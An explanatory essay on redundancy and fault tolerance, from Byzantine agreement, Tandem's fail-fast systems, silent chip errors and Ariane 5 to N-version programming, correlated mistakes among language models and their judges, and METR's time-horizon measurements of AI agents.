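Voting works only if all the voters compare the same votes, and a faulty part can prevent this. Suppose a sensor reports whether an aircraft's wheels are on the ground. A bad connection may produce a voltage halfway between yes and no, which one computer reads as yes and another as no. The computers can exchange their readings, but a faulty computer may send different readings to different computers.

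Engineers at the research institute SRI met this problem while designing flight computers for NASA. The fuel-saving aircraft NASA had in mind would be so unstable that "the wings fall off" if the computer stops for 20 milliseconds, according to Leslie Lamport's slides for *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*. Communications of the ACM reports that NASA paid for two competing designs, one from Draper Laboratory and the other, SIFT (Software-Implemented Fault Tolerance), from SRI. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Lamport, proved that three processors are not enough to tolerate a fault in one of them, contrary to what engineers had generally assumed. Lamport credits the SIFT team with posing the problem before he arrived at SRI.

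The three authors later retold the problem as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, because Lamport had noticed how much attention another computing puzzle got by being told as a story about philosophers at dinner. In the smallest version, a commander orders two lieutenants either to attack or to retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey him.

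Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant says he heard "retreat". Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and did send conflicting orders. The second lieutenant heard "retreat" from the commander, and the first tells him the order was "attack". By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, so no rule can work for three generals when one of them may be a traitor.

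With three lieutenants, each can tell the others what he heard and then follow the majority of the three versions. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants get the same three versions and make the same choice. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has two true versions and one false.

In general, tolerating f faults of this kind takes at least 3f + 1 processors. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f processors and solve the problem just shown to be impossible. With digital signatures, 2f + 1 processors are enough because a traitor can no longer misreport a loyal general's order.

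The problem is less serious for quantities such as angles. The 777 uses the middle of the three proposed values, which stays between those of the two healthy computers whatever the faulty one sends to each of them. This rule can't settle a decision such as whether to disconnect a computer, because there is no middle value.

### Stop, restart and try again

Designers need far less redundancy if a faulty part stops, as the A320's self-checking computers do, because a single spare can then take over. Restarting can rescue a computer that has no spare. The first crew to land on the Moon, in July 1969, landed safely even though the lander's guidance computer repeatedly ran out of room for new jobs during the descent because signals from a radar were taking up its time. Whenever this happened, the software restarted, dropped less urgent jobs, and resumed guiding the descent from its saved progress.

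Tandem Computers sold machines built around stopping and taking over to customers such as banks. Jim Gray, who worked there, explained the approach in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). A conventional system of the time failed about once every two weeks and took about 90 minutes to recover. Its availability, the share of time it was working, was

mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair),

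or 336 ÷ 337.5 hours, which is 99.6 per cent. If a spare could take over in ten seconds, the same number of faults would leave the system available more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

Tandem therefore divided its systems into modules that either worked correctly or stopped, a property called fail-fast. Each module checked its inputs and results, and regularly sent a message to show that it was still running. If the messages stopped, a backup took over. The calculation for twin-engine aircraft in the previous section also applies to paired disc drives. If each disc fails once in 10,000 hours and a repair takes 24 hours, both will be down at the same time about once in two million hours. Gray found that pairs in service averaged more than five million hours between these double failures, partly because repairs took less than a day.

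He also explained why Tandem needed only two copies of a module when von Neumann had needed thousands. Von Neumann's parts kept running when they erred, and a malfunction in any bundle could ruin the whole calculation. In a Tandem system, a fault stopped the module it occurred in and did not spread to others.

Gray then examined 166 failures that customers had reported over seven months, across more than 2,000 systems. This was one failure for every 7.8 years of operation. He estimated that customers had reported only about half of all failures, which would make the true interval closer to four years. About a third of the reports concerned new products with recurring early problems. He excluded these, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, which left 107.

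Mistakes in running and maintaining the systems caused 42 per cent of these failures, and software caused 25 per cent. Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025) attributes another 18 per cent to hardware and 14 per cent to the environment, such as power cuts. Gray calculated that the systems had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. The shares are rough, since they come from one company's customers and people are slow to report their own mistakes. But Gray's study was for a very long time the only one available on the reliability of production computers, according to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017).

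Tandem's software caused few failures for its size. The company supplied about four million lines of it, and Gray guessed that one bug remained in every thousand lines, or several thousand in all. He reasoned that testing removes the bugs that strike every time and leaves those that depend on rare conditions, such as a full disc or two programs changing the same record at the same instant. Conditions have usually changed a moment later, so the same operation works when retried. He called the elusive bugs Heisenbugs and the repeatable ones Bohrbugs, after the physicists.

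To test this, he looked at the error logs of a print-queue program on several dozen systems. Whenever one copy of the program stopped, its partner retried the operation, and the retry failed for only one of 132 software faults. However, this result comes from one carefully built program. Gray also cites a study which found that an IBM operating system's recovery routines kept the system running 76 per cent of the time.

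A retry helps only if the backup is in a different state from the copy that failed. Two processors that run the same program in step, instruction by instruction, will hit the same bug. Tandem's backups instead started from a saved record of the work so far, called a checkpoint, or repeated the whole operation. Repeating an operation relies on transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them happen or none do. If a processor stops after taking money from one bank account but before adding it to another, the system undoes the withdrawal and the backup runs the transfer again.

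### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Operators of large data centres use the same methods on ordinary hardware and assume that something is always broken. Google's Spanner database generally keeps at least three copies of its data in different places, and Google promises that it will be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. When Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics chips (GPUs), it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to chips that had silently computed wrong results (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts such cases at 1.4 per cent of unexpected GPU interruptions in that training. Together these figures imply roughly 430 unexpected GPU interruptions, or one every three hours. Developers can train a model despite these interruptions because they regularly save its parameters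 and restart from the last saved copy.

Silent errors are much harder to handle than crashes because nothing prompts a restart. Dixit and colleagues at Facebook investigated one case in which a database was losing files. The software calculated each file's size before unpacking it, and on one machine it sometimes got zero and skipped the file. They found that a single core, one of the processor's independent computing units, gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The machine had logged no errors. By 2021 Facebook had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

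Google published similar findings that year in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. One example, quoted from the paper in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, was a core that encrypted data wrongly but consistently. Decrypting on the same core returned the original data, which hid the error, but decrypting on any other core produced gibberish. Retrying on the same core would not have revealed the fault, and restarting would not have fixed it.

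Four years later, the problem looked larger. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres had manufacturing defects that factory tests had missed. The industry expected 500 at most. About 1,000 per million could silently corrupt data. A typical AI chip already known to be defective gave a wrong result about once in 1,100 hours of checked running time. A 16,000-chip cluster with one such chip per thousand would produce a wrong result about every three days. Meta's six interruptions averaged one every nine days, but Meta could count only the errors it noticed.

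Running everything in triplicate would catch most of these errors, but Mitra and colleagues think it takes too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computing. Spanner's engineers use checks that need fewer resources. Bacon's *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* describes checksums, short codes calculated from the data that show when the data have changed. Other checks stop the program if a result is impossible, for example if a list that should be in order is not. By default, Spanner also compares its copies of each database once a week. If one copy differs from the others, an operator destroys the bad portion and the system rebuilds it from the other copies. In 2022 Spanner was detecting or preventing silent corruption several times a week.

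Bacon also worked out how many wrong results a bad chip delivers before engineers remove it. Suppose they remove a chip after K detected errors, and that it produces d detected errors and e harmful undetected ones per month. The chip stays in service for K/d months, so it delivers

K/d × e = K × e/d

harmful results. If the chip errs ten times as often, both d and e rise tenfold and the total stays the same, because engineers catch the chip ten times sooner. What matters is the share of errors that checks detect. Each extra check prevents some damage directly and also helps engineers find the chip earlier. The result doesn't hold for a chip that errs so rarely that it reaches retirement before anyone suspects it.

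Software can also recheck a computer's work on a different core. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cloud applications that does this shortly after the original calculation. With one core set aside for checking, the system caught 87 per cent of the errors the researchers deliberately inserted, and 96 per cent with four. Errors from real defective chips may be easier or harder to catch. The system added only 2 to 6 per cent overhead.

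During language model training, a wrong result can spread into the parameters and then into the saved copies, so a restart brings the damage back. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the size of the initial disturbance is a poor predictor of the harm. Some large errors fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and leave lasting damage. The paper's proposed protection kept training close to normal when faults were sparse, and kept the model learning when faults were so frequent that unprotected training broke down.

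## When do redundant systems fail together, and do AI models do so?

Most of the methods in the previous section work because faults usually affect one part at a time. They don't protect against a design mistake that every copy shares, because the copies then all vote for the same wrong answer.

Physical parts wear out at different times because each has its own small flaws and its own history of heat and vibration. A design fault causes an error whenever a certain input arrives. Redundant computers normally receive the same inputs at the same moment, so those that share a fault make the error together. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) therefore warned against assuming that redundancy would work as well for software as it had for hardware.

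McCormick and colleagues give another example of a common-cause hardware failure, in which a bursting engine disables every hydraulic system on an aircraft. Keeping redundant parts apart reduces that risk but doesn't protect against a mistake they all share.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up after about 40 seconds. It carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one running as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

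Both units repeatedly converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed slowly enough for the number to fit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number exceeded that limit in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason within the next 72 milliseconds. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

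The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three could not grow too large. Nobody appears to have checked this against Ariane 5's planned path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' requirements.

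The specification required each unit to shut down after any software error of this type. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy, but here it switched off two healthy units. The Board thought the units could instead have kept sending their best estimates. It also recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

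### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A backup with different software might have saved the rocket, since its programmers might have chosen a larger number format. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some supporters hoped that, with voting, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and so cheaper to develop.

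All of this depended on separately written programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program examined simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

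Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 results, including the launch decision. They counted a failure if the version crashed or if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. To see how many joint failures to expect if the versions failed independently, let p₁ to p₂₇ be their individual failure rates. The chance that no version fails on an input is then

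P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently, the measured failure rates would produce about 126 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

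Versions from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, whereas independent failures would have coincided about twice.

Some versions contained the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as 0. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing tends to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

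*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* later explained that different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same input. For example, two faults in unrelated parts of two programs may both take effect only when several radar points are very close together. Counting only identical faults would therefore underestimate how often programs fail together.

The reply was aimed mainly at Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and co-author of the glossary cited earlier, and his former students. They had argued that Knight and Leveson used a casual process and student programmers, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in their critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs,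 which one of the critics had worked on and whose developers used a method close to the one the critics recommended. That study also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment does have limits. Its programs were short, at between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem, so the size of the effect may be quite different for longer programs or other problems.

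### How much the extra versions helped

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless. *N-version Design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used Knight and Leveson's data to calculate how often at least two versions in a group of three would fail, averaged over every possible group. The table compares that result with the voting formula from the previous section, which assumes that versions fail independently. It also gives the rate at which both versions in a pair fail, calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts.

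| Event | Measured, per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 698 | 698 |
| At least two of three fail | 37 | about 1.5 |
| Both of two fail | 13 | about 0.5 |

Three versions with a vote failed 19 times less often than one version. The formula predicts an improvement about 25 times larger than that, so a designer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

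Three versions also cost roughly three times as much as one. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that they were still the better purchase, because spending the same money on one excellent version would improve reliability less. He expected the advantage to grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this in the Knight and Leveson data, where the gain from voting rose from a factor of 19 to a factor of 47 when they left out the nine least reliable versions.

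The data from Eckhardt and colleagues' experiment suggest the opposite, that voting helps less when the versions are more reliable. In one set of conditions, where a version failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, voting reduced failures 64-fold. In another, where a version failed on 38 in a million, voting halved them. Neither experiment was designed to compare good versions with poor ones, so neither settles the question. But a developer can't assume that the gain measured on early versions will remain after testing has removed the easy faults.

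### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown how programs could fail together even if their programmers never communicated. They considered every program that a team might write from a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on input x. θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

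Write E for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability E[θ]. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is E[θ²], and

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If failures were independent, the formula would contain only the term E[θ]². Var(θ) is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separate teams usually fail together more often than that. Similarly, two students who take the same exam in different rooms tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

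Suppose 1 per cent of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If programs failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. Adding a second program therefore only halves the failure rate, from 0.005 to 0.0025.

Majority voting does even worse in this example. On a hard input, each of three programs fails with probability one half, so at least two fail half the time. The three-program system therefore fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs, as often as a single program. A system that compares two programs and stops when they disagree gives a wrong answer on at most 0.25 per cent of inputs, but it stops on another 0.5 per cent. That trade-off may suit a railway signal, which can turn red, but not an aircraft in flight.

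In the extreme case, each input makes either all the programs fail or none of them, so redundancy doesn't help. Identical copies always behave this way, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. Separately written programs do too if they all follow the same wrong specification. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, difficulty was less concentrated. Two versions failed together about 27 times as often as E[θ]² predicts, compared with a hundred times in the worked example.

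The model explains joint failures better than it predicts them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that engineers rarely know the variance of θ. To measure it, they would need many versions and many failures. The model also describes an average pair of programs, but an engineer has to assess a particular pair. For this reason, Popov and Strigini (1998) tried to model specific pairs in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. Even within a single experiment, one pair can fail together hundreds of times while another never does.

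### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method needs its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, the chance that both fail is

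E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of inputs are hard for method A and defeat half its programs. If the same is true of method B, but only a tenth of its hard inputs are also hard for method A, then a program from each method will fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025. That is a tenth as often as two programs from the same method. If the methods had no hard inputs in common, the two programs would never fail together. On average, a pair with one program from each method cannot fail together more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs.

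In practice, it is hard to know whether two methods tend to produce failures on different inputs. Using a different programming language may prevent a mistake with array indexes but not a misunderstanding of geometry. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways in which redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. They suggested that software might need an equivalent.

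### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies build language models separately, much as the student programmers wrote their versions. If the models made different mistakes, one could catch another's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other from HELM, a set of evaluations run by Stanford. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

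| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

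Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measured agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share an error. These problems probably account for some of the agreement, but they would not explain why it varies so much between pairs of models.

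More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' statistical model estimates that two models from different companies agree on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong if each has average accuracy, and on about 74 per cent if each is one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face the increase was smaller, from about 40 to 45 per cent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend by a different method. Their starting point was a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

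k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they err independently, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so we expect them to agree on 82 per cent. If both are instead wrong on 7 per cent, both are right on 87 per cent, and they agree on 94 per cent. Error consistency divides the agreement above the expected level (94 − 82 = 12 points) by the most there could be (100 − 82 = 18 points), which gives about 0.67. Zero means the models err independently, and one means they fail on exactly the same questions.

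Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on two demanding question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. The trend also held within individual subjects, and harder questions did not seem to explain it.

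Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers current models. Both also rely mainly on multiple-choice questions. Models that write long answers can be wrong in many more ways, so their errors might match less often, but they could also make the same factual mistake in different words.

### When one model checks another

Developers often add redundancy by using one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. If both models make the same error, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong.

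Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges on 39 models and found that each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Meta model as 67 per cent correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Meta model 51 per cent. The preference for similar models remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee that it is independent.

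Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some agreement is desirable, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But if one model ranks a good applicant too low, the other employers' models will often do the same, so applying to more employers helps less than it should.

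### Where shared errors come from

Using models from different suppliers or with different architectures (the general form of a model's calculation) removes only some of their shared mistakes. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points. But average models from different companies and with different architectures still agreed on wrong answers about 40 per cent of the time, three times the random rate. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues also suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different from those of other models.

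Shared training data is a plausible cause of much of the rest. Developers train language models on collections of text that overlap heavily, so a misconception common on the web can reach all of them, and a subject that few people write about leaves the same gap in each. Neither study measured the effect of training data directly, and many companies do not publish enough about their data for anyone to do so. Later training may matter too, since Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and shared mistakes in models further trained to follow instructions.

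Developers also train models on answers from other models, which can pass mistakes along. Goel and colleagues studied this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, training the larger model of each pair on answers from the smaller one. The smaller model got some questions wrong that the larger model could answer after training on correct answers. When trained only on the smaller model's answers, the larger model still got 72 per cent of these questions right. It also learned more when the smaller model's mistakes differed from its own, so diversity was useful in training as well as in checking.

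Running one model several times gives even less diversity than using several models. A majority vote across runs reduces random errors, but if the model gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of questions every time, the vote is wrong on that tenth too. Real models' errors are partly random and partly repeated.

A similar problem arises when language models write the software. They have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, who found that code from a language model varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt, or the setting that controls the output's randomness, did not solve this. A hundred programs from one model may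 therefore provide less protection than a few from teams that think differently. Using several models should help, but they cannot supply a requirement missing from the specification, as the flight path was on Ariane 5.

### Different information

The most promising way to reduce shared errors is to give the redundant parts different information. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes several ways to do this in self-driving cars. A pair of cameras can measure distance by comparing two images, and lidar can measure it by timing reflected laser light. Low sun may dazzle the cameras but has much less effect on lidar, which supplies its own light. A car can also get a traffic light's colour both by camera and by radio. The radio message may be wrong, but not because of a dirty lens or an unusual-looking lamp.

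Different types of sensor can still share a weakness. Thick fog, for example, affects both cameras and lidar. If neither system's training data includes an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one even when their sensors receive clear signals. Using different sensors helps when one sensor gets a poor signal, but covering gaps in what the systems have learned also requires diverse training data.

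Designers must also decide what to do when the parts disagree. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 per cent of obstacles, and each falsely reports an obstacle 1 per cent of the time when the road is clear. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either system reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in 10,000 but brakes unnecessarily about 2 per cent of the time when the road is clear. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, false alarms become rare but it misses about 2 per cent of obstacles. With a third, equally accurate system, the car could follow the majority and make fewer errors of both kinds than it would with a single system, as long as the three do not tend to make the same errors.

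For language models, too, a check that works differently can be better than a second model. A second model that learned arithmetic from the same text might repeat the first model's mistake, but a calculator catches it because it follows the rules of arithmetic. Such checks exist only for some tasks, and there is no equivalent for medical advice.

### What a second model still catches

A second language model is useful even with the measured overlap in errors. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if two models agree and otherwise passes the question to a person. If only one model is wrong, they disagree and the person sees the question. On HELM, the average pair also gave different wrong answers to 40 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The comparison would therefore catch at least 40 per cent of each model's errors, even if the two were always wrong on the same questions.

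Suppose each model is wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and that the HELM figure applies. If the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions, the system accepts a wrong answer on 12 per cent of questions. If each is wrong independently of the other, both are wrong on 4 per cent, and the system accepts a wrong answer on 2.4 per cent. The true rate is probably in between, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. The person has to handle between 8 and 34 per cent of questions, and more when the models' errors differ more.

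So adding a second model might reduce accepted errors by a factor of about two to eight. By contrast, each hydraulic pump added in the first section's example reduced failures a thousandfold, provided the pumps failed independently. Comparing two of the more accurate models could help even less. At an agreement rate of 74 per cent, the comparison might catch as little as 26 per cent of their errors.

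Adding more models helps only on questions where most of them are right. If 60 per cent of the available models would give the same wrong answer to a question, a majority of eleven randomly chosen models is wrong 75 per cent of the time. Even a near-unanimous vote may result from a shared misconception. A developer can estimate how often this happens by testing the models on questions from the intended use with human-checked answers, and counting the questions on which the models fail together.

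## Can a model that sometimes errs complete long tasks reliably?

The questions in the previous section needed only one answer each, but an AI agent that repairs a program or plans a trip takes many steps, most of which rely on earlier ones. The steps are in series, like the hundred parts in the first section, so an agent that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time. It completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of doing so, it would have to err on no more than about one step in 1,400.

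This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent that mistypes a line of code may notice when the program doesn't run, and fix it. Its reliability on long tasks depends on how often it makes mistakes that it doesn't fix. A benchmark of short questions can't measure that, so researchers have to give agents long tasks and see how many they finish.

### A half-life for AI agents

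METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses over a hundred software tasks to measure how long a task a model can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced its main measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time.

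Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Survival statistics calls this a constant hazard rate. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life:

chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T).

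An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts the horizon for any other success rate. If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is T × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.322 T. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T, and each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, Ord's constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate of 15 given how noisy the data are. Ord's model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. Ord's model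 predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, so the agent was failing about three times as often as predicted (20% of the time rather than 6%).

### Hard tasks or hard minutes?

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but 30 per cent of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent would succeed on 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks, because it fails many of the hard ones, and on 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, because it completes most of the easy ones. These match METR's two figures for Opus 4.5. The example has enough adjustable numbers to fit any such pair, so it shows only that differences between tasks could produce the gap.

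The other explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because the early decisions are the riskiest. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. The estimates indicated a falling hazard for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5's unusually large gap, because the model's estimated curve had much the same shape as those of other models.

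Ord may have conceded too much. He had warned in a footnote to his original paper that the hazard would appear to fall across a mixture of easy and hard tasks even if it was constant within each. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like those METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out even a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a 27-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard 54-minute task. In the example above, both happen about 70 per cent of the time. If the hazard falls, the single long run should succeed more often than the two short ones. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data,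 the evidence suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a real rise might mean only that longer tasks are harder per minute, so METR's data do not settle how the risk changes during a task.

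Time horizons have grown quickly since these arguments began. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

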